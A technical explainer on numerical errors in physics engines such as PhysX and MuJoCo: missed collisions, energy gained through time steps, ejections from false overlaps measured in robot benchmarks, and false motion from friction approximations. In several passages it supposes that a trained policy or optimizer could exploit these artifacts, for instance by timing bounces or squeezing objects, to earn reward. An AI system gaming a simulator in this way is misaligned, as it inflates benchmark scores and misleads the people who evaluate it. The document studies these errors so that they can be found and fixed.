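The straight-line assumption fails for a rotating body, whose corners move along curves. Conservative advancement handles rotation without solving an equation for the whole path. At each iteration, Dutta and Dey compute a lower bound on the gap between the two bodies and an upper bound on the speed of any point on one relative to any point on the other. They move time forward by the gap bound divided by the speed bound. The gap can't close faster than the speed bound, so the method never steps past the first contact.

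To see how this works with the hinged rod, suppose a very thin peg stands 40 cm from the hinge and the rod starts 0.06 radians from the peg. The rod turns 0.08 radians in the step, so it ends up 8 mm past the peg and ordinary detection misses the collision. The true impact happens 3 ms into the step. The upper bound on the rod's speed is 10 m/s, the speed of its tip.

1. The gap is 24.0 mm. Dividing by 10 m/s allows an advance of 2.40 ms.
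2. The gap is now 4.8 mm, which allows another 0.48 ms, to 2.88 ms.
3. The gap is now 0.96 mm, which allows another 0.10 ms, to 2.98 ms.

The remaining gap is 0.19 mm. Each iteration covers 80% of the time left before impact, because the part of the rod that will hit the peg moves at 80% of the tip's speed. If the peg were 5 cm from the hinge, each iteration would cover only 10%. The method gets closer to the impact with each iteration but never reaches it, so a program stops at a tolerance or, as Dutta and Dey do, switches to a faster equation solver once the bodies are close.

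The method's logic is sound, but rounding errors can also make it fail. Belgrod and colleagues tested a version for triangles that its developers had designed to err on the safe side. It missed no collisions in three of the five scenes, but it missed 2,470 in a scene with cloth and 258,080 in one with many colliding spheres. They suspect rounding errors in the distance calculations. A program that overestimates the gap even slightly can step past the contact.

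### Speculative contacts

Games and interactive programs often use a method that needs less computation. The engine enlarges each body's bounding box to cover where the body is heading, and looks for other bodies inside it. For each pair, it finds the closest points at the start of the step and creates a contact there, before the bodies touch. The solver then applies the condition d + h·v⁺ ≥ 0, which lets the bodies approach by no more than the gap between them.

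This also works for rotation, but the contact may be in the wrong place. A developer explains in the forum thread *Speculative contacts... Is it like continuous collision detection?* that the bodies might not collide at the points that were closest at the start.

Suppose a tiny ball flies horizontally at 10 m/s past the top corner of a box. At the start of a 4 ms step, it is 30 mm short of the corner and 10 mm above it. The corner is the closest point on the box, 31.6 mm away. The solver treats it as part of an endless sloping wall that faces the ball, and the ball's motion would take it 6.3 mm through that wall. To prevent this, the solver reduces the ball's forward speed by 15% and gives it an upward speed of 0.5 m/s, even though the ball would have cleared the box.

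In *Speculative CCD & contact reports from passing objects*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a developer acknowledges an inherent risk of false contacts but says they usually don't affect the overall motion. That may be good enough for a game, but an optimizer can exploit the forces these contacts create between objects that haven't touched.

The engine can also miss real collisions, because it chooses which pairs of bodies to check from their expected motion, and another impact during the same step can send a body somewhere else. Even when the engine detects a contact, the solver may fail to enforce it. *DeVI* (2026), a study of simulated hands handling objects, notes that engines stop their solvers after a fixed number of iterations, which leaves some contacts imperfectly satisfied, especially when many fingers touch an object at once.

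PhysX has a small speculative margin even without a special mode. According to NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection*, the default settings in metric units create contacts when two shapes come within 4 cm of each other. With 4 ms steps, a ball moving at up to 10 m/s must land in that margin before crossing it, which gives the solver a chance to stop it, but a faster ball can skip the margin.

### Barrier methods

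A barrier method makes the absence of overlaps a condition of every step. The approach is known as Incremental Potential Contact, or IPC, and Ferguson and colleagues extended it from soft bodies to rigid ones. The solver looks for the new positions that minimize a total energy. One part grows as the bodies depart from the motion they would have without contact. Another part, the contact barrier, depends on the distance d between each pair of surfaces:

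B(d) = −(d − δ)²·ln(d/δ) for 0 < d < δ, and zero for larger distances

The barrier switches on when the gap falls below a small distance δ and rises without limit as the gap approaches zero. It cannot prevent tunneling by itself, because d has no sign. A body on the far side of a wall has a positive distance again and a low barrier energy. The solver therefore also needs a swept test:

1. Starting from positions without overlaps, the solver computes a move that should lower the energy.
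2. A conservative swept test finds how much of the move the bodies can make before any of them touch.
3. The solver shortens the move if necessary, makes it, and repeats from the new positions until the energy stops falling.

According to *Convex Collision-Free Regions* (2026), early methods used the time of impact to decide how far the simulation could advance in time, whereas barrier methods use it to limit how far bodies can move in one iteration of the solver. The time step can therefore stay long even when it contains many collisions.

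Rigid bodies need a swept test for curved paths. Ferguson and colleagues compute how far each curve can stray from a straight line, then run a straight-line test that keeps the bodies at least that far apart. If the curve strays too far relative to the gap between the bodies, the program splits it into shorter pieces. The tip of the hinged rod strays about 0.4 mm from a straight line in a 4 ms step.

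The resulting simulator ran the bolt, the net of chains and other mechanisms without overlaps or per-scene parameter tuning. It prevents tunneling, but it was roughly 100 to 1,000 times slower than the other engines, did not preserve energy and offered no direct control over how bouncy a collision is.

Later work has reduced the computation time. *Affine Body Dynamics* (2022) lets a stiff body stretch and shear slightly, so that its corners can travel in straight lines and the simpler swept test applies. It reports running about a thousand times faster than the rigid version. That would roughly cancel the slowdown, although the two comparisons use different scenes. *Midas* (2022) applies barrier contact to jointed robots. Using one limit for the whole scene also slows the simulation, because a single tight contact restricts motion everywhere. *An Efficient Multilevel Preconditioned Nonlinear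 Conjugate Gradient Method for Incremental Potential Contact* (2026) computes separate limits for different regions.

IPC also needs to start with bodies that don't overlap. *S4R* (2026) notes that it can keep bodies from overlapping but cannot separate ones that already do. This is a problem in practice because Zhou and colleagues found objects that start inside their supports in LIBERO, a widely used robot benchmark.

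### What current engines offer

The robot benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues examined run on PhysX and MuJoCo, and neither engine guarantees that bodies stay apart. PhysX offers both swept tests and speculative contacts, but users must enable them. According to NVIDIA's manual, users must turn on swept tests for the whole scene and again for each kind of pair. NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Collision* shows speculative contact as a per-body setting. The developer in the forum thread adds that a scene can mix the two methods but a single body cannot use both.

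Cocos' *Continuous Collision Detection* and Qt's *Obsolete Members for PhysicsWorld* show a similar pattern in game engines, with continuous collision detection off by default. When it is on in Qt, ordinary moving bodies use a swept test, while kinematic bodies, which follow a prescribed path, use speculative contacts. Photon's *Continuous Collision Detection (CCD)* describes only the speculative kind, which suits parallel computation.

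Continuous collision detection (CCD) can miss some collisions even when it is on. According to the Unity 6.6 manual, Unity's swept test covers straight-line motion but not rotation, so it can miss collisions with a pinball flipper. Unity's *Speculative CCD* recommends the speculative mode for such cases but warns that it can also miss collisions or detect false ones. In the software kit from PICO, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, the "continuous" mode protects moving objects only against static ones, so two moving objects can still pass through each other.

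The abbreviation CCD can be misleading too. *MuJoCo Integration*, from the manual for Newton, another robotics engine, describes a "multi-contact CCD" option that allows up to four contact points between two shapes instead of one. This option is unrelated to motion between steps. An update can also break a working feature. Unreal Engine (2026) lists a stability fault in continuous detection for convex shapes in versions 5.6 and 5.7, which its developers fixed in March 2026 for version 5.8.

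A safety score that counts reported collisions could overstate safety even if the engine handled every contact correctly, because some contacts may go unreported. When PhysX makes several swept passes per step, a fast body can bounce off the same object more than once within a step, but by default the engine reports only the first impact. PhysX also doesn't report collisions between kinematic and static bodies unless the user asks for them.

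### What each method guarantees

Every one of these guarantees rests on an assumption about what happens within the step.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Substepping | The engine notices an overlap if v·h/n ≤ s + w | A known limit on speed, and no glancing hits |
| Straight-line swept test | No missed contact, if the program is conservative | Every corner moves in a straight line |
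| Conservative advancement | No step past the first contact, if rounding is under control | A correct upper bound on speed along the given path |
| Speculative contacts | Nothing in general | The closest points at the start are where the bodies will meet |
| Barrier method | No overlap at the end of a step, and a free path from one step to the next | A start without overlaps and a conservative swept test |

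In a barrier method, the path is the series of moves the solver makes while searching for the new positions. This path is enough to establish that a ball has not jumped through a closed box, but it is not the path the ball would take in continuous time.

The other methods have a similar gap, because the engine computes positions only at the ends of a step and must assume the motion in between. If a body's acceleration never exceeds a, its true path differs from straight motion at constant speed between the same endpoints by at most a·h²/8. With a 4 ms step, this limit is 0.02 mm for a falling ball. For a part that a strong motor accelerates at 1,000 m/s², it is 2 mm, which is enough for the part to hit an obstacle that the straight path clears.

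*Uncertainty Quantification Study of a Re-entry Breakup* (2026) addresses this problem for spacecraft debris. Its simulator predicts impacts by assuming that fragments move in straight lines, which is inaccurate at hypersonic speeds. It therefore limits the time step h to the time the fastest fragment needs to travel the length of the smallest one. This keeps the error small but does not prove it harmless. A safety margin of a·h²/8 would cover the bend in the path, provided that a accounts for the largest acceleration an optimizer can produce. It would not cover errors in the endpoints, which come from the same time-stepping.

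## How can a time step add energy that the physics does not contain?

Even when an engine detects a collision, a body can leave it with more energy than it had before. In the continuous equations, that extra energy would have to come from a motor, gravity or a compressed spring. A time step can add energy without any such source, and the simplest example involves no collision.

### A spring that speeds up by itself

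A mass m on an undamped spring of stiffness k has the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², which stays constant in real motion. Explicit Euler replaces x with x + hv and v with v − hω²x, where ω² = k/m. When these new values go into the formula for E, the terms that contain x·v cancel, which leaves

E(t+h) = (1 + ω²h²)·E(t)

Each step increases the energy by the same percentage at every point of the swing. With ω = 100 per second and h = 1 ms, the increase is 1% per step. After one simulated second, or 1,000 steps, the energy is about 21,000 times as large and the swing is 145 times as wide.

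On a suitably scaled graph of velocity against position, the true motion follows a circle whose radius represents the energy. An explicit step moves along a tangent to the circle and always ends outside it, so the error always adds energy.

Shorter steps slow the growth without stopping it. Over one second the energy grows by a factor of roughly e^(ω²h), which is 2.7 at h = 0.1 ms and 1.1 at h = 0.01 ms. Modeled damping hides the growth when it exceeds a fraction ωh/2 of the amount that would just prevent oscillation (5% in this example), because it then removes energy faster than the integrator adds it. A step that looks harmless in a well-damped joint can therefore make a lightly damped one unstable.

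Semi-implicit Euler, which most engines use, avoids this steady growth. Below the stability limit it keeps a slightly different quantity exactly constant:

v² + ω²x² − hω²xv

The true energy oscillates around this value during each swing but doesn't drift. This is guaranteed only while the mass stays attached to the spring, so a penalty contact, which is a spring that switches on and off, doesn't have this guarantee.

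### A bounce that depends on timing

Suppose a 1 kg body hits a floor at 1 m/s. The floor is a penalty contact with a stiffness of 375,000 N/m and no damping, the time step is 2 ms, and there is no gravity. An ideal spring would return the body at exactly 1 m/s. The simulated rebound speed depends on how deep the body is when the engine first samples it at or below the surface.

| Time since that sample | First sample on the surface | First sample 1 mm deep |
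|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | at the surface, 1 m/s down | 1 mm deep, 1 m/s down |
| 2 ms | 2 mm deep, 1 m/s down | 1.5 mm deep, 0.25 m/s down |
| 4 ms | 1 mm deep, 0.5 m/s up | 0.25 mm above, 0.875 m/s up |
| 6 ms | 1.5 mm above, 1.25 m/s up | flying away at 0.875 m/s |

At every step, the engine multiplies the current depth by the stiffness to get the force, applies that force for 2 ms, and moves the body at its new velocity. At a depth of 2 mm the force is 750 N, which changes the velocity by 1.5 m/s.

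In the first case the body leaves at 1.25 m/s, with 56% more energy than it arrived with, and in the second it leaves at 0.875 m/s, with 23% less. Reversing the body's velocity without losing energy takes an impulse of 2 N·s. The true contact lasts 5.1 ms and its force rises and falls smoothly, but the engine computes only two nonzero forces and holds each for a full step. In the first case these are 750 N and 375 N, which give an impulse of 2.25 N·s. In the second they are 375 N and 562.5 N, which give 1.875 N·s.

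The constant quantity of the semi-implicit method gives the result for any timing. Let s be the fraction of a step that the body has spent inside the floor at the first sample that overlaps it, and r the fraction of the last step that the body spends outside after leaving. Then

energy after / energy before = (1 − ω²h²·s(1 − s)) / (1 − ω²h²·r(1 − r))

Here ω²h² is 1.5. Neither the top nor the bottom of the fraction can exceed 1, so the arrival can only lose energy and the departure can only add it. The first case has s = 1 and r = 0.6, which gives a ratio of 1/0.64, or a gain of 56%. That is the most this floor and time step allow. For any floor and step, the ratio can't exceed 1/(1 − ω²h²/4), which limits the gain here to 60%. This upper bound on the gain falls to 10% at h = 1 ms and 0.4% at h = 0.2 ms, and it grows indefinitely as h approaches the stability limit of 2/ω.

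If the timing of the impact is random, the exit speed varies between 0.80 and 1.25 m/s and the average energy gain is about 7%. A user who drops a few objects to check the engine would probably accept that. But a controller can gain more energy than the average, because it influences when a foot or an object lands. At 1 m/s, the two cases in the table differ by 1 mm in starting height.

The percentage gain is also the same at any impact speed, so gains can compound. Ten bounces with the timing of the first case would multiply the energy by 87. A policy can find this timing without any information about h, because the simulation is deterministic and the control period T is usually a whole number of time steps. A motion that makes contact at a favorable moment in one trial can therefore do so again in the next. Damping in the contact would absorb part of the gain.

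### Pushing overlapping bodies apart

Constraint solvers add energy in another way, when they separate bodies that overlap. The speed at which a body leaves is roughly

exit speed ≈ overlap / removal time

A body moving at speed v can sink at most v·h into another during a step of length h. If the engine removes that overlap in one step, the body leaves at no more than v. The body gains energy when the overlap is deeper than its own motion could have made it, because the correction then pushes it out faster than v.

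The entry "Overlapping objects explode" in NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* for PhysX describes two such situations. In one, a user creates bodies that already overlap, and the engine tries to separate them in a single step. In the other, the user sharply reduces the time step of a running simulation, which makes the error worse. For example, a body moving at 1 m/s can sink 10 mm into a wall during a 10 ms step. If the next step lasts 1 ms, removing the overlap requires a speed of 10 m/s, which gives the body a hundred times its original energy. Cheney's soft robots got their extra energy from a similar correction after sinking into the ground.

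### Cans that shoot out of baskets

The most detailed measurements of this effect come from the October 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues. They tested five robot benchmarks with SimuGuard, an auditing tool that records the simulation after every physics step and flags an object if, at a contact, it starts moving faster than gravity or the robot's touch can explain. Most of the experiments run two policies on RoboTwin 2.0, which uses PhysX with h = 4 ms. LingBot-VA predicts future video together with its actions, and HyVLA generates actions from images and a written instruction.

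In one episode, LingBot-VA places a can in a basket and lets go. The can drifts at 0.2 m/s, then one step later moves at 22 m/s, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can weighs 10 g, so it has gained 2.4 J, enough to send it 24 m straight up.

Across 99 such events in the can task, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm between can and basket. In the 35 episodes that the researchers traced, the pieces reported as overlapping were a median of 15 mm apart at the start of the step, and the can moved less than 1 mm during it. The error came from a numerical threshold in the search that PhysX uses to measure the distance between two shapes. The search builds triangles from the shapes' corner points and discards triangles too thin to be useful. Version 5.3.1 applied a fixed limit on size, so it also discarded small but well-shaped triangles, such as a right triangle with legs of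 1.8 cm. The search then ended early with the wrong pair of points, and the engine measured from the far side of a piece instead of the near side. It reported the gap plus the thickness of the piece as an overlap.

PhysX 5.4.0 has a much smaller threshold. In a recomputation with that threshold, 20 out of 20 false contacts disappeared, and four real contacts kept their depth.

The false overlap caused violent motion because PhysX removed it within one step. The stress test with 300 resting poses measured this removal separately. Almost all the poses began with a real overlap of at least 5 mm. Both engines used the same shapes, masses and 4 ms step. A can counted as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and moved at least 4 cm.

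| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed | Removal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, benchmark settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 2.6 ms |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 3.3 ms |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 1.4 ms |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 169 ms |
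| MuJoCo, default contacts (20 ms time constant) | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 38.6 ms |
| MuJoCo, stiffer contacts (8 ms time constant) | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 10.6 ms |

The difference depends on the settings as much as on the engine. In a third engine, Bullet, a can that started 20 mm deep left at 1.02 m/s with the default settings, but at 10.22 m/s after the researchers strengthened the error correction. With the benchmark's settings, PhysX gave the can a median speed of 0.13 m/s when the overlap was below 10 mm and 9.4 m/s when it was deeper. The simple formula therefore overstates the effect of shallow overlaps in this scene.

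To test whether the ejections decided the outcomes, the researchers used their exact replays and changed one setting 0.1 s before the ejection. In the can task, LingBot-VA had 21 failures with an ejection. Limiting the separation speed to 1 m/s turned 18 of them into successes, making the can heavier did so for 14, and using more solver iterations did so for 12.

The ejections were concentrated in five tasks that involve thin-walled containers, where they appeared in 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures. When the researchers replayed every affected episode with a brief speed limit on the ejected object, LingBot-VA's success rate on these tasks rose from 83.1% to 87.3%, and HyVLA's from 90.0% to 91.0%. However, an ejected can sometimes lands back in the basket, and 10 of LingBot-VA's 19 successes with an ejection became failures in the replay.

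Correcting the threshold had a larger effect. In new runs on the five tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, up from 89, and HyVLA in 94, up from 90. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's results hardly changed, going from 721 to 719 successes in 780 episodes.

The correction also changed the ranking of five models. The original engine put HyVLA first, although it came fourth on a real robot. The corrected engine matched the real order, apart from a tie for first place. That result is encouraging, but it is fragile because each model had only 30 attempts on the real robot and several of the gaps between models were one to three successes.

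On the other benchmarks, the effect on scores was mostly small. In RoboLab, which also uses PhysX, removing affected episodes raised one policy's success rate from 28.1% to 28.5%. On the two MuJoCo benchmarks, SimuGuard found ejections in only 7 of 700 episodes, none faster than 1.6 m/s. MuJoCo still had many overlaps to resolve, since 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting states place objects inside the floor or a table, up to 37.7 mm deep. It pushed these objects out at no more than 1.83 m/s, and they came to rest before the policy acted.

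The error caused failures for the policies in this study, and they did not exploit it. RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations, which follow a fixed program and use the exact positions of the objects, failed in the same way. Of 22 failed demonstrations of the can task, 16 contained an ejection.

One of the study's tests is more relevant to optimization because its error occurs without a false contact. In this standard scene, a heavy cube lands on a light one. With h = 2 ms, PhysX let the real overlap reach 32 mm and then shot the light cube away at 63 m/s, nearly five times the speed any body in the scene could reach by falling. The corrected threshold made no difference. MuJoCo with the same step, and the barrier-based simulator of Ferguson and colleagues with a 10 ms step, kept every body below about 3.2 m/s. PhysX handled the other 12 scenes without such an error. Still, a policy rewarded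 for throwing could learn to squeeze a light object under a heavy one.

### Spinning bodies

A body can also gain energy without touching anything. When a thrown book tumbles, its axis of rotation wanders through the book, because the book resists rotation differently about its three main axes. If I₁, I₂ and I₃ are the moments of inertia about those axes and Ω₁, Ω₂ and Ω₃ are the rates of spin, then

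I₁·Ω̇₁ = (I₂ − I₃)·Ω₂·Ω₃

where the dot marks a rate of change, and the equations for the other two axes follow the same pattern. The right-hand sides are gyroscopic terms. They move energy from one axis to another and leave the total unchanged. An explicit step, however, increases the total by exactly

½h²·(I₁Ω̇₁² + I₂Ω̇₂² + I₃Ω̇₃²)

The energy added in a step is never negative, and it is zero only if the spin is steady. For a body with moments of inertia in the ratio 3:2:1 that spins at 100 radians per second about each axis, the first 1 ms step adds 0.56%. This percentage quadruples when the spin doubles, so the added energy can make later percentage gains larger, whereas the spring's percentage stays fixed.

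*Feedback Integrators* (2016) simulated a body with the same proportions, spinning at a rate of 1 about each axis, with a time step of 0.0001. With the ordinary Euler method, the energy error grew throughout the run. The error stayed small with two other methods, one that keeps steering the state back toward the correct energy and one that resets it to that energy at every step.

MuJoCo's manual warns that explicit treatment of gyroscopic forces can make fast-spinning, asymmetric bodies gain energy until the simulation diverges. The developers' first remedy was the midpoint rule, which evaluates the gyroscopic forces halfway through the step. According to MuJoCo's changelog, the rule conserved the kinetic energy of a freely spinning body to machine precision. But it also treated outside forces as constant during the step, which added energy when the body was in contact with something. Version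 3.8.1, released in May 2026, restricted the rule for that reason. An integrator that conserves the energy of an isolated body can therefore still add energy when the body touches the ground.

The developers then replaced the midpoint rule with a correction that estimates how the gyroscopic force changes during the step. According to MuJoCo's changelog, spinning free bodies no longer gain energy. Tumbling bodies now slowly lose energy instead, at a rate per step that grows with the square of h times the spin. In the recommended implicitfast integrator, the correction covers only bodies that move freely. For rapidly spinning bodies linked by joints, the manual suggests the slower implicit integrator.

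PhysX instead caps how fast a body can spin. According to NVIDIA, the old default cap of 7 radians per second kept some objects from spinning realistically, and version 4.0 raised it to 100. At that speed, with h = 4 ms, a body still turns 23° in one step.

### What the remedies cost

The cleanest remedy is to fix the fault that creates the overlap, but the user has to find it first. Users who can't are often advised to try a workaround. *PhysX Best Practices*, in the manual for the open-source game engine O3DE, warns that an object overlapping the terrain "might rocket into space". It suggests switching off the persistent contact manifold, a feature that carries contact data from one step to the next. Zhou and colleagues found that switching it off makes PhysX use a different contact routine, which avoided most of the false overlaps. In new runs on the five container tasks, 3 of 100 episodes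 still had an ejection with the manifold off, compared with none after they corrected the threshold.

NVIDIA recommends limiting the speed at which the engine separates bodies. With a limit of 1 m/s, the 10 g can would gain about 0.005 J from a separation instead of 2.4 J. If the limit is too low, bodies may fail to separate, according to Unity's *Physics defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity*.

Zhou and colleagues measured this side effect by keeping a 1 m/s limit on for whole episodes. LingBot-VA improved from 67 to 81 successes in 90 attempts at the can task. But on a task of placing various objects in a basket, LingBot-VA fell from 18 to 10 successes in 20 attempts, and HyVLA fell from 19 of 20 to 10 of 22. Applying the limit to one object for 0.3 s changed none of the outcomes in 133 episodes without an ejection. This brief limit works for an audit, where the researcher already knows when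 the ejection happened, but not for training.

The limit isn't strict either. In another PhysX benchmark, a test tube left its rack at 4.31 m/s despite a limit of 3 m/s. The limit also applies to each separation individually, so an optimizer could still collect many small gains.

NVIDIA also suggests more velocity iterations, so that the solver makes more passes over the velocities and removes some of the energy added by the separation. The stress test doesn't show whether this helps, because the researchers raised the velocity iterations from 1 to 8 and the position iterations from 10 to 32 at the same time. The exit speed nearly doubled after both changes.

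Softer contacts spread the push over more steps. In the bounce example, cutting the stiffness to a quarter lowers the maximum energy gain from 60% to 10%, but the body sinks about 3.3 mm into the floor instead of 1.6 mm. *Integration parameters*, in the manual for another physics engine, Rapier, describes the same tradeoff, in which softer contacts allow more penetration and very stiff ones may jitter. A few millimeters of penetration may not matter under a walking robot's foot, but they can affect whether a peg fits into a hole.

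Engines can also limit contact stiffness according to h. MuJoCo describes the softness of a contact by a time constant, roughly the time the contact takes to correct an overlap, and by default rejects values shorter than two time steps. When Zhou and colleagues switched this check off in their 4 ms scene, time constants of 4 ms and 1 ms made the simulation diverge. The check prevents divergence but not every gain in energy. In the stress test, the simulation still threw 42% of the cans at 8 ms, the stiffest setting MuJoCo allowed. Changing h can also change the contact model, because a time constant of 5 ms is allowed at h = 2 ms but not at 4 ms.

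A limit that controls energy has to be much stricter than one that prevents a blow-up. For the undamped bounce, an upper bound of less than 1% on the energy gain requires ωh below about 0.2, a tenth of the stability limit. This can be achieved by shortening the step from 2 ms to 0.33 ms, which takes six times as much computation, or by keeping the 2 ms step and softening the floor so much that a body landing at 1 m/s sinks 10 mm.

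When a contact spring is too stiff for the time step h, MuJoCo's new discrete integrator automatically replaces it with the stiffest one that doesn't bounce. According to MuJoCo's manual, this adds damping, which increases as h grows relative to the contact's time constant. A bounce that should return most of its energy may then return too little. Implicit methods make the same kind of error, losing energy rather than adding it.

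## How can vibrating against the ground produce false motion?

A robot on level ground can move forward only if the ground pushes it forward, and a foot gets that push from friction. A time-stepping error in the simulated friction can therefore propel the robot even if the error adds no energy.

Under Coulomb's law, the standard model of dry friction, friction can be at most μN, where μ is the friction coefficient and N is the normal force (the load pressing the surfaces together). When a foot sticks, friction is just large enough to hold it still, up to that limit; when it slides, friction equals μN and opposes the sliding. A vibrating foot keeps switching between sticking and sliding, but the engine computes only one friction force per time step.

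Even that one force is hard to compute. Friction depends on the load, the load can depend on friction, and whether the foot sticks or slides depends on a velocity the solver has not yet computed. Le Lidec and colleagues note that the exact problem can have many solutions, even infinitely many. Engines therefore simplify the problem, and each simplification introduces its own error.

### A load that arrives one step late

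One shortcut is to compute friction from the load at the start of the step. *Irrotational Contact Fields* (Castro, Han and Masterjohn, 2023) describes such a method, called Lagged, for the robotics toolkit Drake.

Suppose a robot slides one foot back and forth on ground with a friction coefficient of 0.5. It presses down with 15 N as the foot slides backward and with 5 N as it slides forward. Friction pushes the foot forward with 7.5 N during the backward stroke and backward with 2.5 N during the forward stroke. If the strokes take equally long, the mean thrust is 2.5 N forward, and a real robot could move this way.

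If the engine reads the load one step late, the first step of every stroke uses the load from the stroke before. With n steps per stroke, the friction forces add up to 7.5(n − 1) + 2.5 going backward and −2.5(n − 1) − 7.5 going forward. Dividing the total by 2n steps gives

mean thrust = 2.5·(1 − 2/n) N

With ten steps per stroke, the thrust is 2.0 N. With two steps it is zero, and with one step it is −2.5 N, so the robot moves the wrong way.

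The delay can also create thrust when the true mean thrust is zero. This happens if the robot shifts its weight halfway through each stroke, so that the load is heavy during the second half of the forward stroke and the first half of the backward stroke. The delay moves one step of heavy load from the forward stroke to the backward stroke, which produces a thrust of 5/n N. The table compares the two gaits for strokes of 20 ms.

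| Time step h | Steps per stroke | Thrust of the real gait | Thrust of the false gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 2 | 0 N | 2.5 N |
| 5 ms | 4 | 1.25 N | 1.25 N |
| 1 ms | 20 | 2.25 N | 0.25 N |
| 0.1 ms | 200 | 2.475 N | 0.025 N |
| Continuous time | | 2.5 N | 0 N |

With a 10 ms time step, an optimizer would choose the false gait over the real one, but at 5 ms it would favor neither. Adding up the energy would not expose the error, because friction still opposes the sliding at every step and the motors supply all the energy.

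The example fixes the load in advance, but the load on a real foot changes with the foot's motion. In one test by Castro and colleagues, a tilted rod slides along the ground at 10 m/s until friction jams its tip and throws the rod into the air. The Lagged method missed this impact at steps longer than 1 ms, although at smaller steps its error shrank in proportion to the step size.

The delay mattered less in another test, in which a simulated robot hand carried a bronze rod around a 3 cm circle fast enough to shake it loose. With 10 ms steps, the time until the rod fell was off by up to 50%, but a method without the delay was about as inaccurate. The delay therefore seems to matter mainly when the load changes sharply within a few steps, as it can under a rapidly tapping foot.

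### Friction that needs motion

Coulomb's law jumps at zero speed, because the slightest sliding in either direction brings the full force μN. Many engines replace the jump with a steep curve. Castro and colleagues use

friction = μN·u / √(u² + u₀²)

where u is the sliding speed and u₀ is a small smoothing speed. When u is much larger than u₀, the friction is close to μN. When u is zero, so is the friction, which means that a foot has to slide a little to get any grip.

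Suppose a block rests on a slope where it needs 80% of the available friction to stay put. A real block doesn't move, but the simulated block speeds up until u / √(u² + u₀²) reaches 0.8, at u = 1.33·u₀, and then keeps creeping at that speed.

Whether this matters depends on u₀. *CENIC* (Kurtz and Castro, 2025), a paper about an error-controlled integrator, uses 0.1 mm/s, so the block creeps 8 mm per minute. It reports default values of 1 cm/s for the biomechanics simulator Simbody and 10 cm/s for two others, Hyfydy and Adams. The exact curve varies between engines, but under the formula above, the block would slide downhill at 13 cm/s if u₀ were 10 cm/s.

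Vibration can turn creep into travel on level ground. Suppose a robot shakes a weight inside its body, which pushes the body forward with a force equal to 90% of the friction limit for a quarter of each cycle and backward with 30% for the rest. The average push is zero, and a real body would stay stuck. The simulated body creeps forward at 2.06·u₀ and backward at only 0.31·u₀, because creep speed rises steeply near the friction limit. If the shaking is slow enough for the speed to settle in each phase, the body drifts forward at an average of 0.28·u₀, or 2.8 cm/s when u₀ = 10 cm/s.

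None of these speeds depends on the time step h, so the creep remains as h shrinks, whereas the error from the late load vanishes. Kurtz and Castro call the first kind of error a modeling error, because the simulated equations differ from reality, and the second a numerical error, because the computer solves those equations inexactly. A gait that depends on creep therefore doesn't exploit discretization error, although it can look just like one that does.

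MuJoCo's contacts creep for a related reason. According to MuJoCo's manual, the friction part of a contact acts as pure damping. It slows the sliding, but no spring pulls the foot back to where it first touched the ground. To reduce slip, its modeling guide recommends a rounder, more realistic friction limit (the "elliptic cone"), stiffer friction relative to the normal force, and a very small solver tolerance. If that isn't enough, an extra pass, Noslip, can recompute the friction without the softness. The developers call this pass ad hoc and warn that it can cause instability when several contacts interact.

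### Solvers that stop early

A solver usually estimates the contact forces and corrects the estimate repeatedly, so stopping early leaves an error. Le Lidec and colleagues report that many engines, including Bullet, PhysX and DART, adopted projected Gauss–Seidel as their default solver. This method corrects one contact at a time, and each correction disturbs the contacts already handled.

For example, a uniform bar with a foot at each end slides broadside, and friction is strong enough to stop it within one step. By symmetry, both feet should stop together. The solver stops the left foot and then the right, but stopping the right foot sets the left one moving again at 75% of its original speed. If the solver ends after this pass, the bar starts to turn. The left foot still moves at 19% of its original speed after two passes and at about 1% after four.

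If the engine processes the contacts in the same order at every step, the error favors the same foot each time, and a policy could learn to steer by scuffing its feet. According to MuJoCo's guide, this type of solver does break symmetry where the physics is symmetric, while the engine's other two solvers preserve it. For typical robots, the developers find the result after ten passes practically indistinguishable from an exact solution. MuJoCo can also check each step by working backward from the computed motion to the forces that should have caused it. A large mismatch between those forces and the ones the solver computed means the solver stopped too soon.

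### Gliding

Other solvers avoid the difficulty by replacing the contact problem with a convex one, which an optimizer can solve reliably because it has no false minima. The mathematician Mihai Anitescu introduced this approach, and MuJoCo and Drake use versions of it. But the change links sliding to lifting. The usual condition for a contact, d + h·v⁺ ≥ 0, becomes

d + h·(v⁺ − μu) ≥ 0

A body that slides steadily has no vertical velocity, so v⁺ is zero and the gap d must be at least μhu. The body glides above the ground at that height while friction still acts on it.

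Some versions of this artifact persist even at small time steps. *An Unconstrained Convex Formulation of Compliant Contact* (Castro, Permenter and Han, 2021) introduced SAP, a solver for soft contacts, and showed that damping in the contact adds to the height. The 2023 paper added two alternatives, Lagged and Similar. The table gives the height for μ = 1, a sliding speed of 1 m/s and a damping time τ_d of 1 ms.

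| Method | Height | At h = 10 ms | At h = 0.1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anitescu's rigid contact | μhu | 10 mm | 0.1 mm |
| SAP | μ(h + τ_d)u | 11 mm | 1.1 mm |
| Similar | μhu | 10 mm | 0.1 mm |
| Lagged | none | 0 mm | 0 mm |

Kurtz and Castro report that gliding in MuJoCo also depends on damping and does not vanish as the time step h shrinks. The Similar contact model has a different lasting error, because sliding makes its contacts stiffer at any h. In the bronze rod test, this stiffening added about 30% to the error even at h = 0.2 ms.

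For a vibrating foot, the changes in height matter more than the height itself. Suppose a foot slides 5 mm to either side of its midpoint, 25 times a second, with a friction coefficient μ of 0.5 and a time step h of 2 ms. Its speed peaks at 0.79 m/s, so the gliding height rises to 0.8 mm and falls back to zero twice per cycle. To follow this path at its highest point, the foot would have to accelerate downward at 19 m/s², about twice the acceleration due to gravity. If only its own weight holds it down, it loses contact in the middle of each stroke, where a real foot would carry a steady load.

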